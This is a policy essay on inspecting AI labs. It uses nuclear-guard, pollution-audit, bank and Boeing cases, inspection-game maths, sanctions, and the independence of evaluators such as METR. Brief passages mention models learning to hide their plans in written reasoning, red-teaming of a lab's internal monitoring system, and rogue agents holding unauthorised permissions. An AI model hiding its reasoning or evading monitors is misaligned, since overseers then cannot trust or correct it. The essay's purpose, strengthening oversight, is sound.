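In late March a former Wackenhut manager wrote to the residents on behalf of guards who feared retaliation. He said that guards exhausted by overtime and 12-hour shifts were napping on duty, and that colleagues woke them to answer radio checks. He asked the NRC not to contact him or tell the companies about the letter. He suggested ways to catch guards sleeping, including cameras in the "ready room", where guards between patrols must stay alert for an emergency.

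The residents promptly passed the letter to their regional office. The NRC Office of the Inspector General later traced what the office did with it:

- On 29 March and 11 April, officials met and decided there was no immediate danger, partly because nobody had substantiated similar complaints before.
- On 30 April, the office sent Exelon a summary and asked it to investigate. The summary omitted the trick with the radio checks and the suggestion to watch the ready room. NRC inspectors began a week-long security inspection of the plant the same day, but it did not cover the complaint.
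- On 30 May, Exelon replied that its investigators had found nothing to support the complaint. They had interviewed nine guards, none from the team that was sleeping, and had never visited the ready room.
- On 22 August, the office closed the case. It had checked Exelon's answer with a telephone call to the plant about the radio checks.

Less than three weeks later, a television reporter told the NRC that he had a video of inattentive guards. Kerry Beal, also a guard, had filmed ten of his colleagues on four occasions between March and August. According to POGO's *Whistleblower Demands NRC Commission Conducts Investigation of Security Violations*, Beal had told his supervisor about the problem in February. The resident inspectors then began checking on guards without notice, day and night. A special inspection team confirmed the problem in November. It noted that the ready room was locked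 and that a filing cabinet blocked the view from outside.

The inspector general found that two of the three allegations concerned Exelon's management, and NRC guidance was not to refer such allegations to the company. NRC's *Review Team Findings with Respect to Inattentive Security Officers at Peach Bottom* (2008) was less critical. It concluded that the office had followed its process for two of the three allegations, and that asking Exelon for more information probably wouldn't have changed the outcome. That is plausible, because guards denied knowing about any sleeping even when the special team interviewed them. But the letter had recommended cameras, which don't depend on anyone's honesty, and the former manager said he would have given the NRC names if it had called him.

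Five months before the case closed, the residents had the warning and the authority to visit at night. The inspector general pointed out that the regional office could have asked them to make such a visit. At an AI lab, a warning from an employee should change what the officials look at next, and they shouldn't just send the lab a vague summary and accept its reply.

### What has changed since METR's warning in 2025

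In October 2025, METR published its review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by AI models and said that its own practices "would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review".

In its review, METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions about how it had trained and tested the models. METR then wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, to check whether their accounts matched, but had managed to interview only one by the time of publication. It also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing had gone into successive models.

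Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the models' written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide its plans. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This looks like an honest mistake, but a company trying to deceive METR could have repeated its first answer.

METR now has much deeper access, including a team at Anthropic. One of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research also spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system. A false story is harder to maintain when evaluators can compare records, interviews and the results of their own attacks.

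The older way of working had not disappeared by October 2026, though. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's own internal report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it removed nothing. The reviewers had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced wider access. METR also wrote that its study of four companies "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

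Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators test specific safety claims made by the developer. This would make it riskier for the developer to mislead them, because a specific claim is easier to prove false than a vague one. But an evaluator who catches a false claim can usually only publish the finding, which may not deter a lab that stands to gain enough from the deception.

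### How likely detection has to be

Suppose a lab gains g from a violation that nobody detects, and loses f if somebody does. It neither gains nor loses by complying. If the chance of detection is p, the violation is worth (1 − p)g − pf on average. That is zero or less when

p ≥ g/(g + f).

If a lab gains g = 10 when it hides its conduct successfully and loses f = 1 when it is caught, detection has to be 91 per cent likely to deter it. If f = 90, 10 per cent is enough.

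Detection is less likely than inspection, because inspectors miss some violations. If they recognise only half of the violations they see, the government must inspect 20 per cent of the time to deter violations when f = 90. When f = 1, deterrence requires catching 91 per cent of violations, but even constant inspection would catch only 50 per cent.

The cost f is what the lab loses on top of giving up its gain. A lab might skip a required safety review, release a model a month early and earn an extra $500 million. A penalty of $1 million a day, as in the FRONTIER Act, would come to $30 million. If the government also took back the $500 million, detection would have to be 94 per cent likely to deter the lab. If the lab kept the money, no amount of inspection would deter it, because it would come out $470 million ahead even when caught. A fine of 3 per cent of turnover, the usual maximum under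 the EU's AI Act, would be $600 million for a lab with a turnover of $20 billion. Together with repayment, it would lower the required chance of detection to 45 per cent.

The formula assumes that somebody weighs up the violation in advance, so it doesn't describe a tired guard or a rogue AI agent. Penalties can still make the lab look harder for unplanned violations, but they can also make it keep quiet about what it finds. The penalty should therefore be much smaller if the lab reports its own mistake. If the penalty is 2 for a mistake it reports and 20 for one it is caught hiding, the lab does better to report whenever it thinks the chance of discovery is above 10 per cent.

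### Why inspections should be unpredictable

Mathematicians study this problem as an inspection game. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) describes the simplest version, in which an inspector chooses whether to inspect and the other side chooses whether to break a rule. If the lab always complies, the government can save money by not inspecting. The lab can then profit by cheating, which makes inspection worthwhile again. Such games typically have a mixed equilibrium, in which each side chooses at random with certain odds. If the lab gains g by cheating when it isn't inspected and loses f when it is caught, the government inspects with probability g/(g + f), so that the lab gains nothing on average by cheating.

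In this model, a heavier penalty doesn't make the lab cheat less often. Suppose an inspection costs the government 1 and catching a violation saves it 50. The government is then indifferent about inspecting when the lab cheats 2 per cent of the time, whatever the penalty. Raising the penalty f from 1 to 90 would cut the chance of an inspection from 91 to 10 per cent, but the lab would still cheat 2 per cent of the time because the government would use the heavier penalty to inspect less. Real agencies similarly cut inspections after a few quiet years.

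A government can avoid this problem by committing in advance to a random inspection schedule. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses a longer game in which the inspector can make m inspections over n periods. The inspected party sees each inspection and can count how many remain. An inspection catches a violation only if both happen in the same period. If the inspector commits to the right random schedule, the inspected party obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain.

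That leaves the time after the last one. For a lab that plans a single violation worth g, with a penalty of b times g, von Stengel's result for the version without commitment gives an expected gain of

g × C(n − 1, m) ÷ [C(n, 0)b^m + C(n, 1)b^(m−1) + … + C(n, m)],

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m periods out of n. Take g = 10 and f = 90 again, so that b = 9, over twelve months. With one inspection the lab can expect to gain about 5.2. With two it can expect 2.2, and with three about 0.7.

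Three inspections a year give an average chance of 25 per cent each month, well above the 10 per cent needed for deterrence. The lab can still expect a small gain from cheating, because it can wait until the third inspection is over and then cheat safely for the rest of the year. If the government instead gave each month its own 10 per cent chance of an inspection, with no yearly quota, no month would be safe. The lab's expected gain would fall to zero, with an average of only 1.2 inspections a year. The budget would have to be flexible, because some years would have four inspections and more than a quarter would have none.

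Fixed inspection dates would be worse than either. If inspections came every March and September, the lab would know which ten months were safe for any violation that leaves no trace. At Peach Bottom, supervisors visited each guard post at least twice a shift, but the layout of the towers gave sleeping guards enough warning to wake up before each visit.

Surprising the lab matters less when a violation leaves records, since an inspector can find January's unlogged training run in March. But the lab must not be able to predict which records the inspector will read. The government should publish the odds of inspection, but choose the dates and samples at random and keep them secret.

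### Punishing the only capable contractor

All of this assumes that the government would impose the penalty. A threat to replace a lab is less credible if no other lab can do the work, because the government would harm itself by carrying it out. Suppose the lab would lose 90 if replaced, but thinks the government is only 5 per cent likely to replace it if it is caught. The expected penalty once caught is then only 4.5, and with g = 10 detection has to be 69 per cent likely to deter the lab. If the penalty is only 20 but the lab thinks it is 90 per cent likely to be imposed, the expected penalty is 18, and detection has to be only 36 per cent likely.

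A threat to replace a contractor is credible when a substitute exists. Exelon fired Wackenhut within days after the Peach Bottom video became public, the Associated Press reported, and hired its own guards that November. In July 2003 the US Air Force suspended three Boeing units from new contracts because Boeing had obtained a rival's documents during a competition to launch military satellites. It also moved seven launches, worth about $1 billion, to that rival, Lockheed Martin, which had a comparable rocket. The suspension lasted 20 months. In 2006 the two companies merged their rocket businesses, so the Air Force could no longer credibly threaten to move launches from one to the other.

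A government could keep an alternative available by paying a second lab to keep its model ready for government work, even if that model is somewhat worse. It could also require the main lab to deposit a copy of its weights in a secure government facility and give the government a legal right to keep running the model after a dispute. The copy would become outdated quickly without the lab's staff, but it might stay useful long enough for the government to move its work elsewhere. Both measures cost money every year, and a second copy of the weights gives thieves another target.

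Smaller sanctions are easier to impose because they hurt the government less. The NRC's response at Peach Bottom, once it had seen the video, was graded in this way. It issued a letter confirming the repairs that Exelon had to make, then approved more inspections than its normal programme allowed, according to NRC. A government could prepare a similar range for a lab:

| Sanction | What it costs the lab | What it costs the government | Would the lab believe the threat? |
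|---|---|---|---|
| Findings letter, with extra inspections at the lab's expense | Staff time and some money | Very little | Yes |
| Withheld payment | Part of the contract's value | Very little | Yes, if the contract defines the failure clearly |
| Fine, plus repayment of the gain | Possibly hundreds of millions of dollars | Lawyers and delay | Yes, if a statute sets the amount |
| Limit on internal use of one model | Slower research | Perhaps a later upgrade | Usually |
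| Ban or prosecution of the people responsible | Careers, perhaps liberty | A few experts | Yes, if records show who decided |
| Suspension from new contracts | Future income | Access to newer models | Only if another lab is close behind |
| Replacement | The whole contract | The lab's staff, and perhaps the weights | Rarely, for a sole supplier |

Penalties for individuals deserve more attention than they usually get. A lab's executives may gain personally from a violation while the company pays the fine, so a fine that would deter the company may not deter them. US courts sent two Volkswagen employees to prison, one for seven years, and Volkswagen stayed in business. A government can likewise prosecute an executive who lied to an inspector and keep using the lab's model. Prosecutors might punish a junior engineer for a decision made several levels above them, so inspectors need good records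 of who approved what.

Limiting a lab's internal use of its AI is probably the most useful sanction when the lab is the government's sole supplier. If officials find that the lab has given AI agents unauthorised permissions, they could order it to withdraw those permissions until it has fixed the monitoring. The lab would lose research time, which it values highly, but the government's own service would keep running. The government should write the full range of sanctions into the contract, with deadlines for moving from one to the next. Otherwise each step will need a new decision by officials who depend on the lab.

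### Which inspectors would catch what

Nobody has compared these methods at an AI lab, so the ratings below are judgements based on the cases and on how each method works. They assume that resident officials are allowed to follow up warnings themselves and have not become too sympathetic to the lab to do so. The ratings for records also assume that the lab keeps them reasonably complete, which is the hardest thing to show.

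| Kind of concealment | Resident officials | Security audits | Access to records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance warning of inspectors | **Strong.** They are already inside and can look without notice. | **Fair.** A staged attack can be a surprise, but the lab knows when most of the audit will happen. | **Strong.** Old logs show what happened before anyone expected a visit, if the lab can't rewrite them. |
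| Behaving differently under test | **Fair.** They see ordinary work, but staff may behave better when they are in the room. | **Fair.** Auditors can check which model is in use, but a staged attack is itself a test. | **Strong.** Inspectors can compare test results with transcripts of everyday use. |
| Keeping talk off the record | **Fair.** They can attend meetings and question people separately, but can't overhear everything. | **Weak.** Auditors can check that the lab saves messages, but won't learn what people said elsewhere. | **Weak.** Deleted or unwritten conversations aren't there, although a gap may raise suspicion. |
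| Misreporting figures that outsiders can't recompute | **Fair.** They can ask how staff produced a figure and make their own estimate. | **Weak.** Most such figures have nothing to do with security. | **Strong.** Raw data lets inspectors recalculate some figures and test forecasts against results. |
| Arranging business to fall outside the rule | **Strong.** They can ask about anything, including work just below a threshold. | **Weak.** Auditors agree the scope beforehand and check against a fixed standard. | **Fair.** A cluster of runs below the threshold would show up, but only if access covers smaller runs. |

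## Keeping inspectors independent of the lab

A resident official with access to every record may go easy on the lab even if nobody bribes her or hides anything. This is called capture, when an overseer drifts towards the interests or outlook of the company it oversees. It usually happens through a series of small decisions that each seem reasonable.

### How an inspector goes soft

The best-known reason inspectors lose their independence from a lab is that they hope to work there. An official may know that the lab pays far better, and that the executive she is about to criticise could one day decide whether to hire her. Even if she has no plan to leave, she would probably like to keep the option.

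Inspectors can become lenient without any reward, because they share the lab's outlook. Many evaluators and lab employees have the same training, friends and fears about AI. After three years among clever people who plainly care about safety, an official may stop checking whether they are right. If every team in the building approves code in forty seconds, the official may start to think that is normal.

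Inspectors also depend on the lab for information. An official can demand a document only if she knows it exists, and employees who volunteer information may stop after she sends a harsh letter. Outside evaluators risk more by upsetting the lab, because it can end their access.

Finally, the lab may pay the inspector. A lab that chooses its own auditor can choose a different one next year, so the auditor has a reason to be lenient even if the fee doesn't depend on the findings. The best evidence on capture is about this arrangement.

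### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to hire auditors, who visit three times a year, measure emissions and report to the state regulator. The rules barred an audit firm from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator disqualify auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (some $480) for an audit, less than the measurements should have cost, so some auditors were presumably not taking them all.

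Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. Their sample was all 473 plants subject to these audits around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, 240 plants kept the old system, while 233 chosen at random got a new one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
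- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for airborne particles, and placed 73 per cent of them just below it. When the engineers measured the same plants, 59 per cent were over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings under the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit.

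The new system cut these false readings by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at plants covered by the new rules. The improvement therefore didn't come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower, or about a fifth of the typical variation between readings. The dirtiest plants improved most. They had the most to fear from an accurate report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. In the year before the study, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to roughly a tenth of the plants.

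The four changes were introduced together, so we can't tell from the experiment which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues found some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped by itself. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. A plant could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody rechecked the readings, and an auditor who needed to be rehired would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. Some false reporting continued under the new system. Auditors placed 39 per cent of particle readings just below the limit, where the engineers found only 14 per cent.

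An engineer can repeat a pollution reading ten days later with the same equipment. Some checks at an AI lab can be repeated in a similar way, such as counting the people who can copy the weights or rerunning a test on a saved checkpoint. But a judgment that a lab's overall risk is low is harder to recheck, so a government should expect the same reforms to help less with such judgments.

### Deference at the New York Fed

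Government examiners don't depend on a bank to rehire them, but they can still become deferential to it. In 2009 the president of the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor and former banker, why its supervisors had missed the coming financial crisis. Beim's team interviewed about two dozen people, mostly New York Fed staff. They described examiners who deferred to the banks and colleagues who were afraid to contradict their superiors. One interviewee reported seeing regulatory capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. Beim recommended hiring people who were willing to disagree.

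Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, joined the New York Fed in late 2011 and examined Goldman Sachs. She secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, which ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life reported on in 2014. In one deal, Goldman had agreed to hold shares for the Spanish bank Santander for a fee, which made Santander look better capitalised. A senior New York Fed official thought the deal was legal but shady. He asked Goldman about a clause that seemed to require the Fed's approval, but didn't press the point. Afterwards, a colleague worried that a tougher approach might discourage Goldman from disclosing such things in future.

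Segarra also concluded that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Her superiors disagreed and asked her to change the finding. She refused, and the New York Fed fired her after seven months in the job. The Fed said it based such decisions on performance, and it rejected her allegations about its supervision. A court dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds, without deciding who was right about Goldman.

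Neither account shows how common the problem was, because Beim talked to people at an institution that had just failed and Segarra was one examiner at one bank. But both describe deference that came from caution and office culture, which a rule against taking jobs at banks would do little to change.

A 2019 GAO report on capture risk at the OCC found that the agency had policies against capture but had left gaps in them, including in how it documented examiners' decisions and dealt with conflicts of interest. A supervisor can have an honest reason to overrule an examiner, but if nobody writes it down, an outsider can't distinguish the decision from capture.

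### Examiners who take turns, and examiners who leave

State and federal officials take turns examining many American banks with state charters, on a schedule that the banks don't control. Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi used this rotation to compare how the two sets of officials rated the same banks.

A study of bank supervision found that federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners, who partly reversed the downgrades at their next examination. Banks also reported worse loans and higher capital ratios under federal examiners, which suggests that the tougher examinations changed the banks' accounts as well as their ratings. More banks failed where state examiners were more lenient relative to federal ones.

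Agarwal and his co-authors found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking. State examiners seemed to give more weight to the local economy, and some had fewer resources. An official who worries that a strict rating will reduce lending in her home town may think she is serving the public, and perhaps she is. Officials at an AI lab could be lenient for a similar reason if they worried that strictness would help a foreign rival.

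Lucca, Seru and Trebbi traced bank regulators' careers through a large collection of online CVs and found that more of them moved to banks when enforcement was intense. If examiners were going easy on banks to get jobs there later, more should have moved when enforcement was weak. Banks may have wanted people who understood the rules. That demand would reward examiners for expertise, but it might also reward them for making the rules complicated.

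Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann, however, found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. A patent examiner decides many cases more or less alone, though, while a team and several layers of managers decide a large bank's rating. Group decisions may limit the influence of one person's hope of a job, but they would do less to counter an outlook the whole team shares.

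### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) goes further than letting companies pay their inspectors by authorising some employees of aircraft makers to approve designs and check compliance on its behalf. It does this because it has too few engineers to do everything itself. When the Boeing 737 MAX entered service, an FAA office of around 45 people oversaw about 1,500 employees in Boeing's delegated unit.

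Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Investigators for a House committee found that a Boeing employee who represented the FAA had agreed years earlier to a plan to play down how new MCAS was, which would help Boeing avoid extra certification work and pilot training.

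The committee also obtained an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Among the delegated employees who answered, 39 per cent said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey doesn't show that pressure caused the crashes, and some of it may have been ordinary arguments about deadlines. But a regulator that relied on these employees should have been alarmed that so many worried about reporting pressure.

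A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve each delegated employee, bars companies from interfering with these employees' work for the agency, and lets the employees contact the FAA directly. An expert panel reported in 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had reduced the opportunities for retaliation. But managers could still retaliate through pay and the rankings used to decide who loses work in a downturn.

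The FAA had also taken back the final inspection of each new MAX. In September 2025 it began letting Boeing do some of these inspections again, with the FAA and Boeing issuing safety certificates in alternate weeks. If the planes are similar, comparing the faults each finds would show whether Boeing's inspectors are more lenient than the FAA's.

A government short of AI experts will be tempted to delegate in the same way, by letting a lab's own safety staff certify that the lab has met its contract. If it does, the government should have a say in those staff members' pay and promotion, speak to them without their managers present, and redo some of their work.

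### How independent METR is

Gyges, who writes the newsletter Very Sane AI, argues that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some lab staff. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside. Gyges adds that METR has only about 35 employees, few of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands. Anthropic could also end the arrangement at any time, which a bank can't do with its examiners.

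Gyges objects to METR's funding too. METR takes no cash from AI companies, but it accepts free use of their models, which Gyges values at millions of dollars. It also received $10 million from a RAND programme financed by Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work. Coefficient's main donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Gyges suspects that Coefficient expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof.

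METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. It refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Its money comes mainly from foundations and individual donors. Britain's AI Security Institute also supports it, and it earns some income from a small contract with the European AI Office. METR says free use of AI models supports its evaluations, research and engineering.

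METR has partly agreed with its critics about authority. In an older statement, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. It made that statement before it had a team inside Anthropic. Amodei has since compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors.

Under its conflict-of-interest policy, METR asks whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail would trust an assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, applies this test to the whole field. He describes investors in AI companies who also finance the charities that back the evaluators, and staff who move freely between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell.

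Disclosure rules can miss a conflict of interest. A METR evaluator who worked on the November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job. METR used a checklist from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve evaluation organisations. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the answer on the checklist was still "No", because it covers only whether evaluators work for the company at the time of the assessment. METR disclosed the job talks itself, though the checklist didn't require it. But disclosure doesn't remove the temptation to favour a possible employer, and METR could have taken the evaluator off the assessment.

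Gyges is right about METR's authority and staffing, but the evidence of bias is weaker. METR said publicly that Anthropic might have crossed its own warning threshold, and criticised the way the company described its research speed. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to have published either statement. But METR has admitted that its need for good relationships shaped its study of four companies, and it left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend. In Gujarat, researchers could measure auditors' bias because engineers had repeated the auditors' readings. Nobody has yet repeated METR's work with the same access, so the extent of any bias is unknown.

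Other evaluators have different ties:

- Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32 per cent of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6 per cent from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations.
- Apollo generally asks the companies it works for to pay the market rate. According to Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it refuses pay that depends on the outcome and removes staff with a financial interest in the company from the evaluation.
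- Goodfire took an investment from Anthropic in 2025 and now has an agreement to assess OpenAI.
- Accenture receives payment from Anthropic for its evaluation. Anthropic has said that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports.

Transluce and Goodfire have both received money connected to Anthropic while working at its main rival, so an evaluator's ties could also make it too harsh on the lab it evaluates.

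AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that evaluators should not have other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies, which would rule out some arrangements. Accenture, for example, appears to have such business with Anthropic, since the two announced a partnership in December 2025 to help businesses use Claude. Accenture is so large that it hardly depends on Anthropic, but the people who sell Claude to its clients may not welcome a damning evaluation.

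Ideology is another source of distrust. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that has financed much of the work on catastrophic AI risk. Such evaluators might trust a lab too readily because its founders share their fears, or be too quick to see danger. A government could address both biases by teaming these evaluators with people from other professions, such as bank examiners and security auditors.

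### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | Main cost | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Lost expertise | Weak. Gujarat already limited auditors to three years at a plant, and false reports were common |
| Cooling-off period | Harder recruitment | Mixed. The hope of a job seems to sway patent examiners, but less clearly bank examiners |
| Random assignment | Some inspectors poorly suited to the lab | Good, but only as part of the Gujarat package |
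| Central funding | A levy or public money | Good, but only as part of the same package |
| Second teams | More staff, and more people who know the lab's secrets | Good in Gujarat. Alternating bank examiners also exposed leniency |
| Publication | Possible leaks, and less frankness from the lab | Suggestive. Banks took less risk after public enforcement |

Rotating resident officials helps keep them independent of the lab, but it also reduces the team's expertise. Suppose an official needs six months to learn a lab's tools and find out whom to ask. In a team of ten with two-year terms, officials spend a quarter of their time learning, so the team does the work of 7.5 experienced people. With four-year terms it does the work of 8.75, and with seven-year terms, the NRC's limit for nuclear inspectors, about 9.3. Because most of the gain comes in the first few years, a term of about four years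 seems sensible, with two or three people leaving each year so that the team never loses all its experience at once.

One examiner saw capture set in within three weeks, and no practical term would be short enough to prevent that. Rotation is more useful for bringing in people who find the lab's habits strange than for preventing capture. Officials could move to another lab and keep most of their general expertise, perhaps after a few months of other work so that they are less likely to carry fresh secrets to a rival.

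A common remedy is a cooling-off period. Federal law, for example, makes a senior bank examiner wait a year after leaving her agency before she can work for a bank she examined. A similar ban would deter some AI specialists from becoming inspectors, because they might not want to lose a year in a field that changes so quickly. The government could reduce this deterrent by paying them during the ban. If twelve officials a year left for the private sector, paying each a year's salary of $200,000 would cost $2.4 million. The ban should also cover job negotiations and apply to outside evaluators who work for the government.

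Having a central body choose and pay the inspector is probably the most cost-effective way to keep inspectors independent. Under the FRONTIER Act, a lab would hire its own licensed verifier, which was the main weakness of the old system in Gujarat. Anthropic's draft bill would forbid fees that depend on the result, but the verifier would still want to be rehired. The Commerce Department could instead keep a list of qualified verifiers without conflicts of interest, assign one by lottery and pay a fixed fee. Because there are only a dozen or so evaluators, all with different skills, the department would need a separate lottery for each kind of work.

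The labs could still provide the money through a compulsory levy, as long as they couldn't choose who received it. Fees alone don't make a regulator independent. American banks pay fees to the agencies that supervise them, and some can switch agencies. In 2007 Countrywide, a huge mortgage lender, left the supervision of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency for that of the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a more lenient reputation and gained the fees. Countrywide nearly collapsed within a year, and in 2010 Congress voted to abolish the Office of Thrift Supervision.

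Second teams cost more, but they are the only remedy here that measures whether the first team has become too lenient. Repeating a random fifth of the work of ten officials would take roughly two more people per lab, or about $510,000 a year at Los Alamos rates. The second team should work from the original records without seeing the first team's conclusions. Some disagreement is inevitable, but if the first team's errors nearly always favour the lab, the inspectors' head office should replace some of that team's members.

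Publication would do little harm if the government is careful about what it releases. It could publish the number of open findings and how often managers overruled their own officials, without naming the lab or describing the fault. An official who disagreed with her managers could also send a written dissent to the inspector general, who would have access to the underlying evidence. Segarra had to carry a hidden recorder to get her dissent heard outside her agency.
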